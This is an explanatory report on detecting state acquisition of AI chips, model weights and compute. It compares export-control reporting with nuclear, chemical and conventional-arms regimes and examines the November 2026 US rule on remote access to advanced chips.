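# Detecting foreign acquisition of AI models, weights and compute

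## What can a state acquire, and what traces does it leave?

Detecting the foreign acquisition of AI means finding out whether a state, or a company based there, has obtained what it needs to build or run frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time and the systems built on them. The subject grew out of export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the specialised chips that train such models, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes the worry in Washington that the chips would speed up Chinese military and surveillance systems. Most public evidence therefore concerns American chips and Chinese buyers, although nearly all the detection methods would work for other pairs of countries.

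### What there is to acquire

Modern AI models are trained and run on chips, processors that do many simple calculations at once. The computing power these chips provide is called compute. A data centre houses thousands of them and supplies power, cooling and the network links that let them work on one problem together. Because some chips are more powerful than others, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates Chinese holdings in this unit by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of the H100.

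Training turns compute and data into weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and retrain it for other purposes, and the developer cannot take the weights back. Model access gives a customer much less, because they can only send questions to the developer's servers and receive answers, and the developer can close their account.

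Which of these a state needs depends on what it wants to do. Tan argues that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions require physical possession of chips, whereas compute rented over the internet is enough for training frontier models, intelligence analysis and most commercial work. A count of only the chips inside a country's borders can therefore understate the compute available to it.

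### Seven routes

| Route | What the acquirer gets | Trace | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful purchase | Chips | Licence file, invoice, customs entries | Exporter, supplier government, customs offices at both ends |
| Diversion | Chips | Missing serial numbers, customs figures that disagree, resale adverts, purchase notices | Exporter and first buyer; customs offices; public websites in the destination country |
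| Rental abroad | Use of chips, then the weights trained on them | Contract, customer file, payments, usage logs | Data-centre operator; sometimes the exporter that equipped it |
| Theft of weights | A model file | Access and network logs | The developer or its cloud provider |
| Download of open weights | A model file | Download log, often with no real name in it | The hosting site |
| Distillation | A model that imitates another | Accounts, queries, payments; resemblances between the models | The developer whose model answered the queries |
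| Domestic production | Chips | Factory output, purchases of chipmaking equipment, company statements | The producing state and its firms; foreign equipment makers for their part |

Lawful purchase leaves the fullest paper trail. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. According to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026), the conditions included screening by the buyer, third-party testing in the United States, and a cap at half the quantity shipped to American customers. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia disclosed $2.4 billion of licensed sales to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October 2026, and then stopped shipping. Licences and invoices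 show what the supplier state allowed and what the customer bought, but not where the chips end up running. Financial Express, citing Reuters, put around 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China.

Diversion is the movement of an item away from the buyer, place or use declared to the authorities. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Diversion leaves traces in China partly because selling these chips is not illegal there, as Epoch AI points out, so sellers advertise. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, but warned that the listings' stock figures were patchy and probably unreliable. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that works from public records, found 56 restricted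 chips in the procurement records of Chinese universities and research institutions, bundled into much larger contracts.

A company that cannot buy chips may still rent them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes "remote access" as using chips in another company's data centre, usually by renting capacity, without receiving the hardware. Renting is not unusual in itself, since OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Tan's Chinese cases include INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that reportedly used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent, which agreed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for access to 15,000. Tan notes that INF Tech's chips would be enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few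 to train a new one.

The law on such rentals has changed, and so have the records they leave. BIS once advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and Tan, writing in May 2026, called the rentals perfectly legal. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence to supply chips for data centres that rent compute above a set amount to Chinese-headquartered companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already barred the practice, a claim that the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with open disbelief. The new rule emphasises know-your-customer checks, a seller's inquiries into who a customer is and who owns or controls it. BIS expects exporters to obtain and keep records of the checks that foreign data centres make, according to the National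 Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Those records identify the tenant but do not necessarily show what the tenant computes. Tan observes that cloud providers generally say they do not monitor customers' work, though they have the technical means.

Theft of weights involves no shipment. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The main record of a theft is in the logs of the developer or its cloud host, which a competent intruder will try to avoid or erase. Export paperwork offers little help. According to Morrison Foerster, the United States created an export category for certain model weights in January 2025, said four months later that it would not enforce the rule that contained it, and removed the category in November 2026. A thief would not have applied for a licence, but the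 category would at least have produced records of lawful transfers to compare with a suspicious one.

Some developers publish their weights, and anyone with an internet connection and enough storage can then download them. Chinese companies have tended to publish theirs, at least for now, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. When weights are public, there is no illicit acquisition to detect, and a monitor can only examine what a state does with its copy.

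Distillation means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, and it requires only access to the model being copied. In the summer of 2026, senior US officials accused Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, of distillation and called the practice stealing. Transformer, which favours tighter export controls, concedes that outsiders do not know how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity.

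The last route is for a state to make its own chips. It then needs no foreign seller of finished chips, but its factories limit how many it can get. Transformer reports that Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors in leaked remarks that he needed 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply 16,000. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* identifies US controls on chipmaking equipment and weaker software for Chinese chips as obstacles. Equipment sales matter most for detection because they leave export records outside China long before any chips are made, though they give only a rough guide to output.

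### Countable chips and copyable files

A chip is a physical object with a serial number, and a sale transfers it from seller to buyer. Both parties' records therefore cover the same goods, and anyone who sees both can compare them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes such a comparison using trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with some $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it does not prove smuggling, because a server need not contain a controlled chip and two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

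A state can steal a weights file by copying it, which leaves the original intact on the developer's servers, so an inventory check finds nothing wrong. The thief keeps no import record that could be checked against an export record. The thief can also make more copies, and deleting one leaves the others. But running the model still takes hardware. A state that steals a frontier model must find chips before it can put the model to work for thousands of officials or engineers, so a good estimate of the state's compute gives an upper limit on how widely it can use the model.

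A state can also use chips abroad by renting them. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data, used Nvidia chips there to build models, and planned to bring the models back to China. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports. If the account is right, an inspector checking serial numbers at the data centre could have found every chip in place.

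### What it means to catch an acquisition

Detection, interception, attribution and legal proof are easy to confuse. Detection means noticing that an acquisition has probably taken place. Interception means stopping an acquisition before it is complete. Attribution means establishing who carried it out, by what route and for whom. Legal proof means showing both the acquisition and its attribution to the standard a court requires.

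An acquisition can be detected without being intercepted, fully attributed or proved in court. "Detection is easier than interception," Epoch AI writes in *Diversion and resale*, because catching a repeat offender once can expose earlier deals. By then the earlier chips may have been running for a year. Attribution can lag too. Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy chief, alleged that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Blackwell chips that were either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand, according to Transformer. Even if true, the allegation does not establish which route was used, and the two routes call for different remedies. The public allegations of diversion that Epoch AI collected add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and courts have not yet tested most of them.

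Detection methods can be assessed numerically, using terms from nuclear inspection. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* says that advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency proposed values in 1977 for measures including detection time, detection probability and false alarm probability. A hypothetical example shows how these measures apply to chips.

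Suppose a buyer declares 1,000 chips at one site and secretly moves 50 of them abroad. If an inspector picks 40 serial numbers at random and looks for each chip, the chance that at least one of them was moved is about 88%. This is the detection probability, the chance of an alarm when chips have been diverted. Now suppose that any given chip at an honest site has a 1% chance of being absent for an innocent reason, such as repair. If the inspector raises the alarm over a single absent chip, the false alarm probability, which is the chance of an alarm when the buyer has moved nothing, is about one in three. Waiting for two absent chips cuts it to about 6%, but the detection probability is then only about 70%. The inspector can improve both figures by checking more chips, but this costs more and is more intrusive.

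Detection is timely if the alarm comes early enough to act on. If the 50 chips need three months to finish the job they were taken for, a yearly visit may reliably detect the diversion but still come too late. For a stolen file, the time available may be only the hours the transfer takes. An alarm is only the start of an inquiry. The IAEA states in its safeguards glossary that an anomaly in its seals or cameras does not necessarily mean that anyone has removed material, and that checking the material itself shows whether anyone has.

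No one can calculate the detection probability for real chip smuggling this way, because nobody knows how many shipments escaped notice. Epoch AI assumes a median of about 25%, guided by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud.

### Three watchers

A supplier government enforcing its own law has the strongest access. It can require licence applications, compel exporters to hand over records, and carry out end-use checks, which are visits or inquiries to confirm that an exported item is where the buyer said it would be and is being used as declared. Tan notes that the United States can also use its foreign surveillance law to collect intelligence on foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, which is one argument for letting Chinese firms stay on American clouds. These powers are weaker abroad. Visiting a Malaysian warehouse requires Malaysian cooperation, and Tan cites official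 audits that found BIS already stretched by checks on hardware alone.

A rival state making estimates has no right to see anyone's records, so it relies on national technical means (satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing), spies and public information. The United States is in this position with Huawei's chips, although it is the supplier state for Nvidia's. Public estimates illustrate the difficulty. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because coverage is limited and the infrastructure is opaque. ChinaTalk's second piece called *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used demand to estimate about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, almost the same as the first piece's estimate from supply. The two analysts had not shared their numbers beforehand, which makes the agreement more convincing, but the second piece acknowledges that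 they could both be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

An international body that checks declarations would have only the access its members had agreed to. No such body exists yet for AI. The usual model is the IAEA, whose inspectors compare states' declarations of their nuclear material with records, measurements and samples. The IAEA also maps "acquisition paths", the sequences of steps by which a state could obtain material for a weapon, without judging whether the state intends to take them. An AI body could examine the seven routes in the same way, identifying what traces each would leave if someone used it.

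These watchers differ in how much they depend on supplier reports, meaning what exporters and the states they ship from declare. The supplier government uses them most. A rival's estimate may rely on them indirectly, through Nvidia's published sales or a third country's customs figures, and an international body would need them to check a buyer's declaration. There may be no such report for a stolen file or a Huawei chip bought in Shenzhen.

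## How far do nuclear, chemical and arms regimes rely on supplier reports?

International bodies already collect declarations from exporting states about the nuclear equipment, chemicals and conventional arms they send abroad. The regimes differ in whether the importing state must also declare what it received, and in what the inspecting body can do when the two declarations don't match.

### Nuclear equipment

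The IAEA's traditional safeguards track nuclear material, mainly uranium and plutonium. A weapons programme also needs equipment that contains no nuclear material, such as centrifuges for enriching uranium. Exports of this equipment come under the Additional Protocol, which a state can accept in addition to its basic safeguards agreement. The standard text is the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), usually called INFCIRC/540.

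Article 2.a.(ix) of the protocol obliges a state to report each export of an item in Annex II, a 42-page list that includes reactors, heavy water, nuclear-grade graphite and specially designed parts for enrichment plants. The state must give the item's identity and quantity, the date of export, and the place in the receiving country where the buyer intends to use it. Reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter. The government has to get this information from whoever holds the goods. On a declaration form from Myanmar's atomic energy authority (DAE Myanmar, 2018), respondents state whether they have any Annex II equipment to declare, and those who answer yes are sent to a second form. This method depends on people knowing the list and answering honestly.

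The importing state has no routine duty to report the same equipment. It must confirm the exporter's information only if the IAEA specifically asks, and then has another 60 days to reply. An item shipped on 1 January need not appear in a report until 30 May. Even if the IAEA asked the importer about it that day, the answer could come almost seven months after the shipment.

The protocol bars the IAEA from checking all this information "mechanistically or systematically". If the information is inconsistent, the state gets a chance to explain before the IAEA draws a conclusion. Inspectors can then ask to visit the location the importer identified, take environmental samples there and examine production and shipping records. An importer that denies receiving the item will not have identified a location, but the IAEA can still choose one itself. Inspectors must then begin with environmental sampling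 and may go further only if the samples do not settle the question.

The protocol does require both sides to report trade in one group of goods. A state must declare exports of more than ten tonnes of unprocessed uranium in a year to another state for non-nuclear purposes, and a state that imports more than ten tonnes for such purposes must also declare it. The IAEA can compare these figures without first suspecting anything.

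Export reporting began as a voluntary scheme. In Hansard (1993), the record of the British Parliament, a minister described how the United Kingdom took part. His department would report licensed transfers of nuclear equipment every quarter, while the European Commission reported exports of nuclear material for all twelve members of the European Community. The British equipment reports covered only transfers to countries outside the Community, and they would not have included an item that left without a licence.

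The protocol made this practice a legal duty for states that accept it, but governments rejected two stronger proposals during the negotiations. According to the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Additional Protocol*, a history from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, Washington strongly supported reports on dual-use equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, but negotiators dropped the idea before the first draft reached the IAEA's board in 1996. A later volume, *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010), says they also dropped a proposal from IAEA staff to verify certain imports. The resulting duty covers the most specialised goods, and the IAEA relies on the exporter's report unless it finds a reason to ask questions.

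### Refused orders and customs figures

An export report records a completed sale. A manufacturer that turns down a suspicious order has nothing to report, although the order may be better evidence of a secret programme than many completed sales. Since 2006 the IAEA has tried to collect information about such orders through a voluntary outreach programme. *Unfair Trade* (Tarvainen 2009), written by the then head of the agency's trade analysis unit, explains the premise that a state with an undeclared programme has to buy sensitive items on the open market and leaves traces when it does. By the end of 2007, IAEA staff had approached some 20 states, and several were already passing on information about export denials and enquiries that their companies had not fulfilled.

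The enquiries are useful because they are detailed. *Analysis of Nuclear Relevant Information on International Procurement and Industrial Activities* (Marinova, 2014) describes states giving the IAEA the complete original enquiry, which may not adequately state the buyer's intended use for the goods. An analyst can compare it with enquiries sent to companies elsewhere, which no single company could do. But the IAEA has no right to this information. Its staff proposed that the board ask all member states to volunteer it, and the committee that considered the proposal could not agree on any recommendation. Tarvainen also notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, then 45 exporting states that coordinate their controls, circulated refusals among its members so that none would unknowingly license what another had denied. The IAEA did not regularly receive those notices.

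IAEA analysts also use trade statistics, which do not depend on anyone choosing to help the agency. Mead's *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst* follows an analyst who compares states' declarations with national statistics and with Comtrade, the United Nations trade database. She looks for differences in quantities, dates, places and the names of buyers and sellers. The agency monitors trade in uranium and reactor parts regularly, and examines goods such as lasers, pressure transducers and carbon fibre case by case. If an outlier remains unexplained after this analysis, the agency can question the state or send inspectors.

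Customs data is limited because it groups goods into broad categories. Marinova describes searches by the standard codes that customs offices use worldwide. These codes do not separate carbon fibre for centrifuges from carbon fibre for bicycles. A search can show that a country has imported an unusual amount of something, but the analyst usually has to go back to the seller to learn what the goods were.

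Much of what the IAEA knows about trade therefore comes from suppliers, but not all of it comes from their governments' formal export reports. Tarvainen wrote that formal declarations under safeguards agreements do not provide the kind of data needed to analyze smuggling networks.

### Chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires both sides of a transfer to declare it. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents and their closest precursors, which have few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry uses Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, compare the two sides' annual declarations. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* notes that discrepancies emerge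 from this comparison.

Sending and receiving governments very often report different figures for the same chemical transfer. For 2023, states declared 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members, according to the OPCW (2025), and 807 of them were above the size at which a declaration is compulsory. The two governments' figures disagreed for 567 of those 807, or about 70%, and the disagreements involved 89 states. By contrast, both the sender and the recipient notified the OPCW and declared the transfer for 28 of the 29 declared transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals. Only the recipient did so for the remaining one.

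The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) lists the causes of mismatches between states' declarations, most of them mundane. Officials confuse litres with kilograms, or kilograms with tonnes. An entry of "1,500 tonnes" means fifteen hundred tonnes in some countries and one and a half in others. A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January appears in the exporter's figures for one year and the importer's for the next, creating a discrepancy in each year. Exporters sometimes name a transit country as the destination. A government may also be unaware of shipments into its own free ports.

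Some discrepancies appear even when both states have followed the rules. The convention lets a government leave out mixtures that contain 30% or less of certain chemicals, but a stricter government can count weaker mixtures too. In one of the OPCW's examples, an exporter that counts everything above 10% declares 25.8 tonnes, while an importer that applies the 30% limit declares 21, so the 4.8-tonne difference doesn't mean that any material is missing. In another example, the exporting state requires reports only from companies that each ship more than a set amount, although the convention calls for the national total. This leaves out smaller exporters, so the state declares 1.2 tonnes while the importer declares 2.6.

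The rules can also hide a real difference. The OPCW treats a gap in the figures for a Schedule 3 chemical as a discrepancy only if it is above 30 tonnes. One worked example begins with a gap of 35 tonnes, of which the exporter traces 20 to a mislabelled chemical. The remaining 15 tonnes no longer count as a discrepancy, even though they are unexplained and a diversion of that size would look the same.

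A mismatch is weak evidence of diversion if honest transfers often produce one too. Suppose that one transfer in a hundred involves diversion and that diversion always makes the two figures disagree. If 70% of honest transfers also disagree, a mismatch raises the probability of diversion from 1% to only about 1.4%. If honest transfers disagreed as rarely as Schedule 1 transfers did, at one in 29, a mismatch would raise it to about 23%. Twenty-nine transfers are too few to fix that rate precisely, but the difference between the two results is large enough that the exact rate hardly matters.

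Schedule 1 figures probably match better because governments notify the OPCW of each transfer, and there are very few. For the other schedules, governments add up a year's trade in each chemical with each partner, which leaves far more room for error. In 2017 the OPCW surveyed its members on how they collect the data, hoping to reconcile the figures, but seven years later it reported that most large transfers still did not match.

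Matching declarations also cannot reveal a transfer that neither side declares. In November 2018 OPCW inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at Barzah, a site of Syria's military research centre. Comparing trade declarations could not have raised the issue unless somebody had declared a relevant transfer. By the end of 2024 the OPCW still did not have the technical information to close the matter.

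### Conventional arms

The UN Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly created in December 1991, also invites both exporters and importers to report. Each year, states may declare their transfers in seven categories of major weapons, including tanks, combat aircraft, warships and missiles. Governments can count these large weapons individually, which avoids the errors over weights and mixtures that occur in the chemical regime. But participation is voluntary and has declined since the early 2000s, and the UN has no inspectors to settle disagreements. China stopped reporting for about a decade from the late 1990s, in protest at American entries for arms sales to Taiwan.

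The Security Council's expert panels do more of their own investigating. The panel on North Korea, which operated from 2009 to 2024, received reports from governments but did not rely on them. Its members examined seized cargo, asked manufacturers about serial numbers, followed ships through their tracking signals, studied satellite images and interviewed people involved in the trade. Supplier records still mattered, though usually later. Once investigators had a component, the manufacturer could often tell them who had bought it first.

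In July 2013, for example, Panama stopped the North Korean freighter *Chong Chon Gang* on suspicion of carrying drugs and found missile parts and fighter aircraft under sacks of Cuban sugar. The ship's papers mentioned only the sugar. Cuba said the weapons were obsolete and on their way to North Korea for repair. Panel members inspected the cargo in Panama, but Panamanian officials had found the weapons, and no exporter's declaration had prompted the search. The panel depended on the Council's consent and closed in April 2024 after Russia vetoed its renewal.

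### Iraq before 1991

IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha under a safeguards agreement, while Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for weapons elsewhere on the site and at other sites around the country. The *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Additional Protocol* describes a programme that depended heavily on imports, including centrifuge components, uranium-processing equipment and specialised high-voltage power supplies. The exporting states did not report these items to the IAEA, and the safeguards rules of the time gave them no basis for doing so.

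In the year before the 1991 Gulf War, several foreign governments were tracking and intercepting purchases for Iraq's centrifuge programme, but they did not tell the IAEA. The Brookhaven history says that telling it would probably not have helped much, because the purchases did not show where in Iraq the equipment was going. At least one state suspected a site at Tarmiya and, after the war, advised the first inspectors to look there for centrifuges, but the site turned out to separate uranium with large magnets instead. Inspectors uncovered the whole programme through the access that the Security Council gave them after Iraq's defeat, together with intelligence tips and environmental samples.

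Export reports would have filled part of this gap. They might have led the IAEA to ask Iraq about the centrifuge components years earlier, but they would not have revealed the uranium. Iraq had declared the ore concentrate it bought from Niger and Portugal, and did not misuse it. For the secret programme, it produced more than 100 tonnes of its own, which it did not then have to report at that stage of processing.

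### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked in the Dutch centrifuge industry, ran a network that sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. American and British intelligence services were following the network before it became public. In October 2003 they had a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, diverted to an Italian port, where officials found centrifuge parts bound for Libya. A Malaysian engineering firm had made the parts, which had travelled through Dubai. The firm said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. Libya renounced its weapons programme in December 2003.

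Tarvainen recalls that the IAEA also had weak early indications about Libya, but says there was no clear understanding of whether they mattered. Export reports could hardly have clarified this. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates had an Additional Protocol in force in 2003, so neither had to report the shipment. Even to file a report, the Malaysian authorities would have had to know what the parts were. Tarvainen makes a similar point about free-trade zones, where a government may not know what passes through, and adds that a government taking part in the trade will not declare it.

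The IAEA set up its trade analysis unit in 2004, after Khan's network came to light. Earlier safeguards had covered individual facilities and later whole states, but the network had spread its work across several countries so that no single government would see much of it.

### Fordow

In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders announced that Iran was building an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Their intelligence services had been watching the site for some time. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant four days before the announcement. It insists that it broke no rule because, in its view, it only had to declare a plant 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. The IAEA held that Iran should have declared the plant when it decided to build it. Satellite images later allowed the agency to check Iran's account independently. Iran said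 construction began in 2007, but the images showed building work at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006.

No public account credits an export report with the discovery. Iran was by then building its own centrifuges to a design it had acquired from Khan's network, so foreign exporters had no complete machines to report. Much of what it still needed from abroad was dual-use material and machinery, which negotiators had left out of the Additional Protocol's reporting. UN sanctions had also banned most sales of specialised nuclear equipment to Iran since late 2006. Such a ban leaves the export record empty, because companies either stop selling or sell without declaring it.

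### When a supplier's report is worth having

Intelligence services gave the first known warning in all three cases, but none of the cases is a good test of supplier reporting. Iraq's suppliers had no duty to report, Khan's Malaysian supplier worked in a country that had not accepted the duty, and Iran made the centrifuges itself. Notorious failures are also a skewed sample, because there is no case to study when a buyer gives up because the seller would have to report the sale. The IAEA keeps confidential the enquiries that companies voluntarily report to it, so the public might not hear if one had exposed a programme early.

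The record suggests that a supplier's report is most informative when only a few companies can make the item and almost nobody needs it for anything else. Those companies know what an ordinary order looks like, and even an enquiry they refuse can be revealing. A precise list of controlled items helps them recognise what to report, but it also tells buyers what to avoid. For example, a state that can build its own centrifuges will instead order the metal and machine tools, which have thousands of other customers. Advanced AI chips only partly meet the two conditions for informative reports. Very few companies design them, but resellers handle them in large numbers and most buyers want them for ordinary business.

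Declarations from both the exporter and the importer are better than one alone, provided that they describe the same thing. Serial numbers would prevent most of the innocent errors seen in the chemical regime, because the two declarations could be matched chip by chip instead of by quantity. They would not remove the confusion over transit countries and free ports, which Khan's network exploited. If the importing government is hiding the goods, two declarations are also of little use unless the exporter reports honestly and someone has the authority to investigate the difference.

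A more basic limit is that matching exporters' and importers' figures covers only one journey at a time. If a buyer in Malaysia imports chips openly and then secretly flies some to China, the two sets of figures still agree. Detecting the second journey requires a record at the next border or an end-use check.

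## What must chip exporters and data centres report, and what do the reports miss?

Suppose a Malaysian data-centre company orders 128 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, from a manufacturer in Taiwan, and a distributor in Singapore handles the sale. Since 19 November 2026, this sale has needed a US licence, even if the servers never enter the United States. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. National Law Review (2026) notes that BIS kept this rule in force worldwide when it rewrote its chip controls in November, and that a chip remains covered when built into a foreign-made server.

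### The shipment and its paperwork

The first check happens before the chips are made. Nvidia designs its chips but pays a foundry, a contract factory, to make them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a foundry must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip. Federal Register (2026) lists three ways to overcome the presumption, all based on who designed the chip or who packages it. The rule aims to stop front companies from ordering chips for someone else. In 2024 the Taiwanese foundry TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo was found in a Huawei processor. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

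The server manufacturer records which chips go into which server, mainly to handle repairs. This is the most detailed record in the chain, but it belongs to the company, and BIS sees it only on request.

Before shipping anything, the seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence. The application names the buyer, any intermediaries and the end user, and gives the quantity, value and intended use. BIS can consult the Departments of Defense, State and Energy before deciding. BIS's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* makes the applicant's and recipient's certifications on the form part of the regulations, so a false one has legal consequences. The seller may also obtain an end-user certificate, a statement signed by the buyer about who will use the goods, where and for what.

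Customs offices see the shipment next. These servers leave from Taiwan, so the customs records are in Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia, and there is no American customs filing. If the servers left from California, the exporter would have to file an electronic declaration before departure, giving the recipient, destination, value, licence number and export control classification. American customs officers, statisticians and BIS could all see that filing. Ordinary customs codes don't distinguish a server full of H200s from many less powerful machines.

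Even a complete American export filing names the final recipient only "as known at time of export", according to Ford, a customs consultant. Exporters must be able to show what they knew then, but they do not have to update the filing if the servers later move.

The licence application, the certificate and the customs filing will normally agree, but this doesn't confirm who the end user is. All three rely on what the buyer told the seller, so if the buyer lied, they will all name the same false end user.

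### End-use checks

Officials see the servers at their destination only if they carry out an end-use check. American officials can visit a buyer before BIS grants the licence or after the goods arrive. BIS reported about 1,500 checks in its 2023 fiscal year, then a record, but these covered every kind of controlled good in some 60 countries. The agency had fewer than 600 staff in the mid-2020s, and CNAS noted in 2025 that one export control officer was responsible for Southeast Asia and Australia. The administration has since sought a much larger enforcement budget, so the current figures may be higher.

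Inspectors can sample sites at random, as they can serial numbers. If 50 of 1,000 foreign sites with American AI chips have secretly sent their chips elsewhere, visits to 60 sites have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of the 50. Sixty visits would be only 4% of the checks BIS made in 2023. On average, though, the inspectors would find only three of the 50 sites.

Getting a list of the 1,000 sites is harder. Exporters can send chips to most of Europe without a licence, so BIS has no application naming the site. BIS can ask the exporter or the manufacturer, but that works only for a buyer it already has reason to look at.

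On-site checks also need the host government's cooperation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New export controls on advanced computing and semiconductor manufacturing items to China* describes a US policy of tightening restrictions on companies whose governments prevent these checks. The policy discourages refusal, but if a government still refuses, officials don't get to see the chips.

### The November 2026 rule

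The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its new rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting computing power in third countries, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies from restricted countries. A company falls into this group if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The list of countries changes over time, and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) still includes Cambodia, which BIS had removed earlier in the year.

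TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. It therefore takes about 758 H100s to reach the threshold of 12 million, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch. The H200 has the same TPP. Nvidia's newer B200 has more than twice the TPP, so about 333 of them reach the threshold.

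This is a small data centre by current standards, but in about five months a tenant with 758 H100s could supply as many chip-hours as DeepSeek reported for the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024. DeepSeek's figure was about 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, which calculate as fast as H100s but exchange data more slowly. The 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech reportedly used in Indonesia would come to about seven times the threshold.

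The rule adds together "linked data centers", so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a cluster between two buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites with no such link count separately, so a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 in total, without passing the threshold anywhere. It would struggle to train one large model this way, because training one requires the chips to exchange data constantly, but it could run finished models or many smaller experiments.

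BIS claims that its 2023 rules already barred such rentals. If so, they would close part of this gap. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS reads those rules as applying when a restricted company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than half of the computing power. Suppose the Malaysian company's 1,024 H200s are the only chips in its data centre. If a Chinese tenant uses 800, the new threshold applies. If it uses 600, it is below the threshold but has more than half the capacity, so the older control applies. If it uses 500, neither applies.

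The law firms' summaries do not make clear whether an operator must add up the computing power it provides to several unrelated Chinese customers. In describing the threshold, some refer to access for "a company" and others to access for "companies". Katten advises tracking it by customer group. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as key issues for companies to raise with BIS before the comment period ends on 19 January 2027.

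The exporter must keep records of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knows about a forbidden use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. This removes an obvious advantage of not asking. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* had already described BIS guidance against such "self-blinding". The exporter must be able to produce its information but does not routinely send it to BIS, so BIS will often see it only if it investigates.

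The duty continues after delivery. If the Malaysian company begins renting more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese customer in 2028, the change counts as a new transfer that needs permission. Operators that were already providing this much computing power to such customers before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. BIS will learn about these arrangements from operators that apply, but it will receive no report from an operator that does nothing.

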